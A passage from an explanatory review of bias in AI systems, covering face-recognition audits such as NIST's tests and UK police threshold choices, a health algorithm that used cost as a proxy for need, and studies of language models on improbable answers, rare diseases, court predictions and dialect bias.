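The speed of the improvement makes it unlikely that darker women's faces are inherently hard to classify. Missing data is a plausible explanation for the earlier errors, and Microsoft reported that it had expanded its training data, focusing on skin tone, sex and age. But it had also improved the classifier, so the re-audit can't show how much each change helped. By then the companies also knew how the test set had been built, and they may have tuned their products to do well on similar photographs.

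### The US comparison of 189 algorithms

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognizing who they are. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained that people often cited studies of sex classification as evidence against recognition systems the studies had not tested.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluated 189 mostly commercial face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. It used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from police mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. For most of these people the records gave a country of birth but no race, so the researchers compared people born in 24 countries with relatively little history of long-distance immigration.

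False positive (false match) rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three. In good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than men, but this difference was smaller than the one between regions.

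Several algorithms developed in China reversed part of this pattern and had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, so these faces can't be inherently harder for every algorithm to tell apart. Chinese developers probably trained on more East Asian faces, but they may also have tested on more of them and kept the designs that did best. Grother and colleagues could not compare the training sets.

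False negatives depended more on the photographs. In mugshots, which police took with equipment designed to work for all races, African American and White people had the lowest rates. In photographs taken hurriedly at border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. A shortage of training data alone would not explain why the order of the groups changed with the photographs. Albiero and colleagues found that hairstyles accounted for women's extra false non-matches but not their extra false matches, which is consistent with this difference between the two kinds of error.

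Grother and colleagues also criticized the many academic studies that compare groups' false negative rates after setting a separate threshold for each group, so that all groups have the same false positive rate. Almost every real system uses a single threshold for everyone, so this method hides the differences in false positives, which are usually larger than the differences in false negatives.

Grother and colleagues found no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups for some developers' highly accurate algorithms for searching large databases. An industry average is therefore a poor guide to any one product, and the researchers advised owners to test their own algorithm on their own images.

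NIST still publishes comparisons of this kind in *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables it last updated in March 2025. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that three in 100,000 comparisons overall produce a false match. It then reports the false match rate for each of 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. Each comparison pairs two people from the same group, which is a harder test than pairing people at random.

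*Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports that the top-performing system in March 2025 wrongly matched women over 65 from West Africa 358 times as often as men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe. The article cites the Federation of American Scientists. Both error rates could still be small. If the men's rate were one in a million, the women's would be about one in 2,800. That may be tolerable for unlocking a phone, where the algorithm compares two faces, but not for a search that makes millions of comparisons.

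NIST lists underrepresentation in the training data as one possible cause of such differences. Underrepresentation can raise a whole group's similarity scores, so that more pairs of strangers exceed the threshold. But NIST also attributes false positives mainly to anatomical similarity between faces, and its tables contain no information about training data that could distinguish between these explanations.

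### The UK Police National Database

British police search the Police National Database when they have a picture of an unidentified suspect, perhaps from a security camera. Software from the company Cognitec compares the picture with about 19 million custody photographs and returns those whose similarity scores exceed a threshold. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, to test the software, and published the results on 4 December 2025.

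The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that testers photographed 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. They searched for these people among about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and White men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer, and with no threshold set, the software ranked it first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was absent from the database, so anyone the software returned was a false positive.

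The table shows how the results changed with the threshold. The second column gives the percentage of searches that found a volunteer who was in the database. The columns after it give the percentage of searches for volunteers who were not in the database that returned somebody else.

| Threshold | Correctly found, everyone | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
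|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

At lower thresholds, the gap in false positive rates shrinks as a ratio but grows in percentage points. At 0.80, the rate for Black volunteers was more than 100 times the rate for White volunteers, a difference of about 5 percentage points. At 0.70, it was only about four times as high, but the difference was 39 percentage points.

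The ratio at the 0.80 threshold is very uncertain because the White rate of 0.04% probably comes from a single false match, which would explain why its standard error is also 0.04%. The difference in rates was still highly statistically significant. Rates also varied within groups, with Black men at only 0.4% at this threshold and Asian men higher than Asian women.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false positives in the test, but the software then missed more people who were in the database. It found 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of White and 86.9% of Black volunteers.

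Setting a separate threshold for each group might solve the problem for Asian volunteers. Their scores seem to run higher than White volunteers' scores for both correct and incorrect matches, so a stricter threshold could bring their results close to those of White volunteers. No threshold can correct the problem for Black volunteers, because the software was worse at telling their faces apart. At a threshold of 0.80, it found 98.7% of White volunteers with almost no false positives, but at 0.85 it found 96.8% of Black volunteers and still had a false positive rate of 0.6%.

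A false positive puts at risk the person whose custody photograph the software wrongly returns. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person police are looking for, so the false results also depend on whom police search for. NPL estimated who would be the top candidate in false results at a threshold of 0.70 if the people searched for had the same ethnic and sex mix as the people arrested in England and Wales. Asian men made up about 7% of arrests but 27% of the false top candidates, compared with 1% and 9% for Black women and 69% and 29% for White men.

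The shares in police work would be different because NPL's database contained equal numbers from each group. The police database is also about 100 times larger, so each search has more chances to find a stranger who looks similar. Security camera pictures are often much worse than the volunteers' photographs, which affects the scores of both correct and incorrect matches. The test is therefore better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it is in police work.

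### What the police did about the threshold

Drawing on internal documents, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the problem for more than a year before the results came out. In September 2024, police chiefs received the testers' findings, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold that would greatly reduce the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

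The two percentages combine correct and incorrect matches, so it is hard to judge how much useful information the police lost with the higher threshold. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about seven correct matches per 100 searches for people in the database. The loss could be much greater with poor pictures from security cameras. To measure it, police would have to know how many of the extra candidates returned at the lower threshold were the right person.

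The Home Office and the council refused to disclose the threshold they had returned to. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that, at the threshold police use, the software finds more than 99% of people who are in the database. NPL's table suggests that this threshold is about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women was at least 9.9%. The Home Office said the bias occurred "in a limited set of circumstances".

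Its main defence was that trained officers check every possible match and look for other evidence before acting. Wilding and Boffey found that, according to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But nobody knows how many people police had questioned by mistake. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had been in regular contact with the Home Office but had not heard about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing.

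### The replacement algorithm and the events of 2026

The Home Office had already bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same volunteers and nearly the same database. Idemia's algorithm uses a different scoring scale. Every correct match scored at least 3,981 and no incorrect match scored above 3,051, so any threshold between these values gave perfect results for every group.

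Outside that range, some differences between groups returned. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, but the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. At a threshold of 7,727, there were no false positives, but the software found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of White and 92.5% of Black volunteers, a statistically significant difference.

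The new algorithm therefore appears to be much better, and the wide gap between the two sets of scores is reassuring. But the perfect result depends on the threshold and on good photographs. NPL cautioned that poorer images could change the scores and require a different threshold. The test included only 60 Black women, so it can't rule out false matches for up to about 5% of Black women. Police could also choose a lower threshold again if they wanted more leads. Researchers at MCTD, a technology-policy centre in Cambridge, noted that the Metropolitan Police's live system likewise had to be set at or above a certain threshold to avoid significant differences between groups.

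The Home Office has become less careful in how it describes the replacement. In December 2025 it stated that the algorithm could be used "at settings with no significant demographic variation". Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published on 4 November 2026, called the algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The replacement is also late. Wilding and Boffey reported that the Home Office expected it to be in operation in 2026, but in November the Home Office promised it to forces "from next year".

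The same announcement included plans for a watchdog that could seek a court order to stop a police force from using a technology, and a requirement for independent tests of bias by age, sex and race. The Home Office intends to put these powers into a new law, according to its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). Essex Police had already paused its use of live face recognition cameras, which scan passers-by, over possible accuracy and bias problems, as the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reported in March.

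A week after the Home Office announcement, the police inspectorate published the inspection ministers had requested. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage, the inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on matches without making enough other checks. In a few cases this led to inappropriate action. The human check that the Home Office had relied on was therefore weaker in practice than it was meant to be.

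According to CaraComp, the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The 74% figure may include searches of other databases, but it is hard to reconcile with the strict threshold of 2024, at which only 14% of searches returned a possible match.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores that a commercial algorithm had given to patients at a large American hospital, the information it used, and the patients' later outcomes. With these data, which most auditors lack, they could check whether the algorithm was predicting the right thing, as well as whether its predictions were accurate.

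The hospital used the scores to select patients with complex needs for a programme that gave them extra help, such as more attention from nurses and primary-care appointments. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others in the upper part of the range. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs in the coming year from past insurance claims and did not use race.

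The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so an audit that checked only the accuracy of the cost predictions would have found little wrong. But at the same score, Black patients were sicker, with worse laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

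Cost was a poor proxy label for need because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the difference averaged about $1,800 a year. Possible reasons for the lower spending include difficulty getting to appointments or taking time off work, less trust in doctors, and doctors treating Black patients differently.

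To estimate the effect on who received help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until no more such swaps were possible. In the simulation, the Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation uses information on patients' illnesses that a predictor would not have in advance. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three models on the same records, changing only what each model had to predict:

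| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

All three cases used the same patients and the same information about them, so only the choice of label can explain the differences. This is much stronger causal evidence than Gender Shades or the police test could provide.

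More records of the same kind would not have helped. With ten times as many insurance claims, a model could estimate more precisely how much less the health system spends on Black patients. Claims from equal numbers of Black and White patients would still record spending rather than illness. The fault is therefore a structural distortion, even though the researchers could correct it by using a different column of the same records.

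The company that sold the algorithm checked the finding on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. It found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. When the company and the researchers developed a score that combined predictions of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

The number of chronic illnesses is a proxy too. Doctors can record only the illnesses they diagnose, so a group with less access to care may look healthier than it is. But the hospital wanted to find people who needed care, and the number of illnesses was clearly a closer measure of that than cost. Cost would be reasonable to predict if the programme's only purpose were to save money.

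### Which causes the audits can identify

The cause of the bias is clearest for the health-care algorithm, because the researchers could change the label and leave everything else alone. The British test shows the effect of the threshold almost as clearly, because NPL could apply five thresholds to the same searches. The police chose the setting, and their choice determined whether they saw no false matches or a great many. The software would still have a weakness with Black volunteers at any setting, though, and the threshold controls how often that weakness causes harm.

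Missing data could explain that weakness. Idemia's perfect results on the same photographs show that a better algorithm can avoid it, but the two companies' products differ in many ways besides their training data. The low false positive rates of some Chinese algorithms on East Asian faces are better evidence for the explanation, because the developers probably had more photographs of East Asian people than of any other group. The improvement after Gender Shades also supports it, because at least one company reported collecting more data. None of this shows that training on equal numbers of faces from each group would be enough, and in the experiments with balanced faces it was not.

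NIST's 50-group tables don't show what causes the gaps between groups. If an algorithm has a large gap, its developers may have trained it on too few faces from one region, used a design that suits some faces better than others, or never tested it on older African women before release. Identifying the cause would require developers to publish the make-up of their training data, or to retrain the same algorithm on a different mix and submit both versions to NIST.

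## Tests of language models on improbable answers and rare cases

A language model that gives a common diagnosis to a patient with a rare disease may still have judged reasonably, because the common illness has a higher base rate. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by choosing tasks in which the question fully determines the answer, such as decoding a message. If a model does worse on such a task when the answer is an unusual piece of text, the rarity of the text does not justify the extra errors.

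### Ciphers and word order

McCoy and colleagues argued that models favour frequent answers even where frequency is irrelevant, and tested the idea with a simple cipher. It replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so "the boat leaves at nine" becomes "gur obng yrnirf ng avar". The researchers gave the model the coded text, told it to shift each letter back 13 places, and checked whether its output matched the original. They used both likely sentences and word sequences that hardly ever occur, such as "the nine boat at leaves". The rule is the same for both, so a program that followed it would decode them all perfectly.

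A June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sequences and 13% of the unlikely ones. It correctly reversed the order of a list of words 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not. One mistake, on a text coded with a shift of 12, which is far rarer online than 13, illustrates the problem. The correct answer was a sentence about something that had not been planned from the beginning, but GPT-4 gave a fluent English sentence that had little to do with the coded letters: "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

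The cipher test results show misjudgment because every letter was legible, so the evidence should have outweighed any expectation about what people usually write. Relying on knowledge of English would be sensible for someone guessing a missing word in a smudged note.

They are also old. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On the cipher, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely. In all four tasks that varied how likely the answer was, it also tended to write more before answering when the answer was unlikely.

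o1-preview had much less trouble with rare tasks than with rare answers. It correctly formed acronyms from the second letter of each word 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for the usual first letter, although it needed far more reasoning. A clear difference in accuracy appeared only when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", the model was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse.

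Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, give the best evidence of where the error arises. They tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 25 texts made of real English words and 25 made of nonsense words. With a shift of three, it decoded all of the English texts but only 28% of the nonsense. Yet when they asked it to write a program for the same job, every program it wrote worked on both kinds of text. The model could state the rule correctly but often failed to carry it out. (Nonsense may also be harder for a more mundane reason. Models process text in chunks that are often several letters long, and unfamiliar words break into unusual chunks.)

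Musawi and Lu also looked at what two reasoning models wrote while decoding nonsense. QwQ-32B frequently wrote that its answer might be wrong because the result was not English, and it ran out of space before giving a final answer. DeepSeek-R1, which they tried on only one text in February 2025, wrote the same thing but then answered correctly. Most coded messages decode to ordinary language, so a nonsensical result is a good reason to check the working once, but not to check it again if the first check finds no mistake.

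Letting the model run a program would avoid this error, a remedy that McCoy and colleagues suggest.

### Familiar questions with unfamiliar answers

Nobody seems to have published results from the same cipher test on a 2026 model. The closest recent evidence comes from questions that resemble a well-known puzzle but have a different answer.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

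They tested nine models:

- **From 2026:** GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B
- **From 2025:** GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1
- **From 2024:** Llama 3.3 70B

On average, the models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 human volunteers did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% of them correctly and 50.5% of the real ones. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from answering as if the riddle still had a trick. Memorization seems to be part of the cause, because the more of a riddle the models could recite from its opening words, the better they did on the original and the worse they did on the altered version.

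I would count this as giving too little weight to the evidence, as with the cipher. The word "Monday" shows that the question is not the usual riddle, and most of the volunteers noticed this. The models' answer is still partly defensible, because most people who ask about a cowboy and a Friday are telling the riddle, and the altered question still ends by asking how this is possible, which suggests a puzzle.

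The result may not apply to the same models in normal use, because none of them had extended reasoning switched on. Even without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled most of the altered riddles correctly. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 older models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Instructions to reason in a structured way reliably improved their results but did not close the gap.

Models make a similar error when no particular puzzle is involved. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions in which the destination is close enough to walk to, but the errand is to have the car washed or repaired. Walking is usually right for a short distance, and models averaged 40% on this category, the hardest in the test. Pictures can lead to the same error. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that five models that accept images always recognized that a normal animal had four legs. They were right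 only about 25% of the time when shown altered pictures of animals and other subjects, such as a puma with five legs. A five-legged puma is so unlikely that a blurred photograph of one should not convince anybody, but these pictures were made to show the extra leg.

Newer models are much better at puzzles in general. In *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026), each puzzle gives three clues to one Dutch word, and each clue on its own also fits other words. GPT-4.1 solved 59.2% of the puzzles and GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, solved 88.8%, while the best human volunteer solved 61%. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and at least one of them solved 72 of the 75 riddles that all nine attempted. Neither test compares likely answers with unlikely ones, so the gap that McCoy and colleagues found could persist at higher accuracy, though it must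 shrink as models approach 100%.

### Diagnosing rare diseases

Symptoms seldom point to only one disease, so a model's wrong diagnosis can have several explanations. The model may have learned about the disease but wrongly ruled it out, it may not have learned enough about it, or the patient description may have omitted details anyone would need to recognize it.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on 176 cases from *House M.D.*, a television drama about a doctor who solves medical mysteries. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, named the right disease in 16% of cases. The three models from 2025 did better. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33%, GPT-5 mini 37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 39%. All four were more accurate on common conditions such as meningitis than on rare ones such as Erdheim-Chester disease, in which certain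 immune cells build up in the bones and organs.

These scores are weak evidence of whether the models ignore rare possibilities. Each model turned a fan website's account of the episode into a case description and then diagnosed the patient from that description, so it could have left out the vital clue before it began the diagnosis. A program marked the answers by comparing spellings, which can reject a correct diagnosis given under another name. The show's writers also chose diseases that would surprise the audience, so a model would often lose marks for giving the most probable diagnosis for a real patient with the same symptoms.

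*MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on real hospital patients. Software searched discharge notes for rare diseases, and four medical students checked the results, which left 145 patients with 192 diagnoses. The software also extracted each patient's symptoms and other findings, which the researchers gave to five freely downloadable models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 32B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B, OpenBioLLM 70B and Mixtral. Llama 3.3 did best, ranking the correct disease first for 20% of the diagnoses and in its top ten for 40%.

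The researchers asked the models for the ten most likely *rare* diseases, so the models cannot have failed this test by overlooking rare diseases as a class. They failed to choose the right one, which was hard because the descriptions listed an average of 128 findings per patient. Many of those findings probably had nothing to do with the rare disease, and a single finding could be associated with more than 1,000 diseases. Patients whom the models diagnosed correctly tended to have more of the documented signs of their disease.

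The quality of the description can matter more than the choice of model. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes RareSeek-R1, an existing model trained further on about 149,000 texts on rare diseases, a third of them hospital records. Its first answer was correct for 68.4% of 4,306 patients when it received their full notes, but for 19.2% when it received only the symptoms that software had extracted from those notes. The patients and the model were the same, so the missing information must explain the difference.

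However, the 68.4% may overstate the model's ability. Full notes can include scans, genetic findings and responses to treatment, and doctors may have ordered those tests and treatments because they already suspected the disease.

Evidence also suggests that models lack some knowledge of rare diseases. When Yang and colleagues gave several existing models the same training on rare diseases, the models' accuracy rose by an average of 11.8% on notes from the hospitals that had supplied the training records and 9.6% on notes from other hospitals, but only 4.4% on cases that consisted mainly of symptom lists. Further training on worked examples of diagnostic reasoning added 9.5%, 7.9% and 3.9% respectively. Knowledge seems to help less when the case is poorly described. On 283 patients from the other hospitals, RareSeek-R1's first diagnosis was correct in 71.9% of cases, compared with 57.8% for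 GPT-5, released in August 2025. RareSeek-R1 can also look up links between genes, symptoms and diseases in a database, which helped most when the patient's notes included genetic results.

A model with specialist training can perform poorly on patients unlike its training cases. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) describes a model trained on cases invented by GPT-4o. It put the right disease in its first five answers for 88% of new cases by GPT-4o, but for only 44% of cases invented by Claude, another company's model. This is ordinary sampling bias, and training on both kinds of case largely corrected it, raising the second figure to 78%. RareSeek-R1's results suggest that it avoided this problem, at least at the outside hospitals where it was tested.

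In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models on 8,567 cases at two stages of care, which makes theirs the most useful comparison for separating the explanations. At the first stage, the models had only what a doctor would learn at a first visit, such as the patient's age and medical history. At the second, they also had laboratory results and scans. RareLens, the team's own system, combines the answers of several language models. The table shows where the correct disease appeared on each system's list, as a percentage of cases, with Llama's results from the hospital notes for comparison.

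| System and information | First | Second to fifth | Not in the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, first visit | 57.1 | 15.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-5, with test results | 81.0 | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| RareLens, first visit | 65.5 | 14.1 | 20.4 |
| RareLens, with test results | 88.4 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.3, extracted findings | 20.3 | 15.6 | 64.1 |

In 15% of cases GPT-5 listed the right disease at the first visit but ranked another above it. This is not necessarily an error, because the other disease may have been more likely given the information available. In another 28% the right disease was not among its first five. Once GPT-5 had the test results, it omitted the right disease in only 8% of cases. At least 70% of its earlier omissions were therefore corrected, so it must have known most of the diseases it had omitted. But some of the test results, such as a biopsy, may have nearly established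 the diagnosis, so GPT-5 might not have recognized these diseases from more ordinary evidence.

Missing information only partly explained the models' errors. Using the same first-visit information, RareLens correctly diagnosed 26% to 51% of the cases that each individual model had got wrong, so those models had either misjudged the evidence or lacked knowledge that others had. In a separate study with 23 physicians and 1,287 cases, RareLens and physicians who used it both did better than unaided physicians.

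All the rates in this study are probably higher than they would be in a clinic. Many of the cases came from published case reports, whose authors knew the diagnosis when they chose which details to mention. The reports are also public, so the models may have trained on some of them. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and none of these studies includes the newest general models.

### Common diseases with unusual symptoms

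A patient can also be a minority case by having a common disease in an uncommon form, such as a heart attack without chest pain. Tests of language models on such patients are hard to find. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, worries that software that decides how urgently people need care will fail a woman who can say only that she feels "just off". But the column's figures are about a scale that emergency department nurses use, which the software would replace, so they are not evidence about the software itself. In an audit of 5.3 million visits, this scale failed to put about a third of the people who needed life-saving treatment in the most urgent category.

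Yang and colleagues come closest to testing this, although their patients had rare diseases. They counted how many documented signs of the disease appeared in each patient's notes. More than half of the patients had at most one. RareSeek-R1 still put the right disease in its first five answers for 79% of these patients, compared with 84% of those with more than four signs, a surprisingly small difference. But the count depended on software that extracts symptoms from notes, so a patient whose typical symptoms were described in unusual wording would have looked atypical. The notes also contained the other evidence doctors had gathered, which someone asking a chatbot for advice at home would not have.

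A better test would use pairs of cases that differ only in whether the symptoms are typical. It would also need to establish how often people with each set of symptoms have the disease. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a model's 5% estimate for a heart attack is accurate.

### Rare diseases among ordinary patients

Another weakness of tests made up of patients with rare diseases is that they don't penalise false alarms. In practice, a model that suspected a rare disease in everybody would send large numbers of healthy people for needless tests, as in the earlier example of the screening programme.

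*RareAlert* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by mixing about 39,000 cases of rare disease with about 120,000 others. Each model had to estimate the risk of a rare disease from the information available at a first visit. The AUC, the measure used in the chest X-ray experiments, was 0.68 for GPT-4o mini, 0.896 for GPT-4.1 and 0.905 for GPT-5. The team's own screening model reached 0.917. The better models did not disregard rare diseases.

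The team's model caught 77.8% of the rare diseases and correctly cleared 93.5% of the other patients, and about 82% of the patients it flagged had a rare disease. This last figure depends on the researchers' mix of cases, about a quarter of which were rare diseases. *RareLens* puts the true share of people with a rare disease at between 3.5% and 5.9% of the population. If 500 of 10,000 patients had a rare disease, the model would flag 389 of them along with about 618 others, so only about 39% of the flagged patients would have a rare disease. That might be acceptable for a first check, but a doctor who expected 82% would be badly misled.

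The rates of 77.8% and 93.5% might not hold elsewhere either. The team found its rare diseases in published case reports and took many other cases from hospital records. If the rare-disease cases and the others came mostly from different sources, a model could have told them apart partly by writing style. It would then do worse in a clinic where one doctor wrote all the notes.

### Predicting human-rights judgments

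Another kind of minority case is a court case with an unusual outcome. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) collected 30 recent freedom of expression judgments from the European Court of Human Rights and scored GPT-5.4, a model from 2026, on 22 of them. The model read the facts and the relevant national law, then predicted whether the court had found a violation.

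The court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so answering "violation" every time would have scored 77%. GPT-5.4 was right in 82% when it received only basic instructions, and in 77% when it received either an expert's description of the legal test or the court's own guide. The equal scores don't prove that the model always answered "violation", since it could have made mistakes in both directions. But Raina and colleagues list a bias towards predicting a violation among its recurring errors.

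Three law students graded the written reasoning and found that the expert's instructions improved it, but this did not affect whether the predictions were right. On a five-point scale for thoroughness, the reasoning averaged 4.27 when the prediction was correct and 4.20 when it was wrong, so a reader could not have spotted the mistakes from the quality of the argument.

One case, about Turkish restrictions on photocopies and printouts sent to prisoners, shows both misjudgment and missing information. The court accepted that checking large numbers of these papers for hidden messages would be an unreasonable burden on prison staff. GPT-5.4's analysis missed this. The model also leaned towards calling the restriction unlawful, partly because a lower Turkish court had done so, although a higher court had overturned that ruling. But the parties had agreed that the restriction had a basis in law,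 which the model could not have known because the researchers had not given it the parties' submissions.

The study is too small to measure the bias. Of its 22 cases, 77% involved a violation, so only five had the less common outcome. A model that recognizes 45% of such cases would still miss all five about one time in 20. The study also covers only one model and one article of the European Convention on Human Rights. About half of the cases could fall within the period covered by GPT-5.4's training data, so the model may have seen some of the judgments.

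Even a firm tendency to predict violations could be sensible where the facts leave the outcome uncertain, just as "healthy" was the most probable answer for everyone in the screening programme. Asking the model for probabilities would help show whether that is the case here. If it gave the five unusual cases a 60% chance of a violation and the others 90%, it would have distinguished between them, but the yes-or-no format would have hidden this. If it gave every case 77%, it would have learned only how often the court finds a violation.

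The 77% also applies only to cases that reached a judgment on this question. The court first decides which applications are admissible, so the judgments cover only a selected group of applications, a problem known as selective labels. A lawyer using the model to advise someone on whether to apply would need a different base rate, and more judgments of the same kind would not provide it.

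## Tests of language models grading dialect and non-native writing

A text can be a minority case because of its wording, even when its content is ordinary. This matters when a language model acts as an LLM judge, meaning that it grades pieces of work or chooses between them. A student who writes a correct solution to an equation in slang deserves the same mark as one who writes it in textbook English.

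Researchers test whether dialect or style affects a model's grades by using matched texts, which give the same content in two forms. The model has no other information about the writers, so any consistent difference in its scores must come from the form. The method comes from studies in which people rated speakers after hearing recordings in different dialects. It depends on careful rewriting, because a slang version that drops a step of the argument is no longer the same answer. A matched test also can't show whether the form should have affected the score.

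### African American English

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4, on 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. The researchers put each version into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says this tends to be", then measured the probability that a model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

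The models' adjectives for the dialect were closest to the stereotypes of African Americans that people in the United States reported in 1933, and were even more negative. When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the adjectives were much more favourable. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the strongest associations were all positive when the prompt named the group and all negative when it only used the dialect.

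The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs.

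These averages include a second set of tweets that did not have matching content, so they don't measure the effect of form alone, although Hofmann and colleagues report broadly consistent results for the two sets. The models also judged each case from a single tweet, which no court would do. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the models had learned the association than of how much it would change a real decision.

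### Side-by-side comparison

Using a model to rank job applicants may make the bias worse, because ranking involves comparing people. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

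The researchers measured the gaps with Cohen's d, which here is the average difference between the paired scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the models rated the tweets separately, the standard versions did better on nearly every trait. The gap was 0.59 to 0.69 for being articulate but below 0.2 for determination.

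Most of the gaps grew when the models were given both versions together. DeepSeek-V3's gaps grew by 52% on average, and Llama 3.1 8B's grew for almost every trait. Other versions of Llama were biased in the same direction, but presenting the tweets together did not consistently increase their bias.

Ranking applicants can do harm even when the score gap stays the same. A gap of a tenth of a point seldom matters if everyone who scores above 3 gets an interview, but in a ranking it decides the outcome whenever two applicants are otherwise equal.

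### Questions asked in dialect

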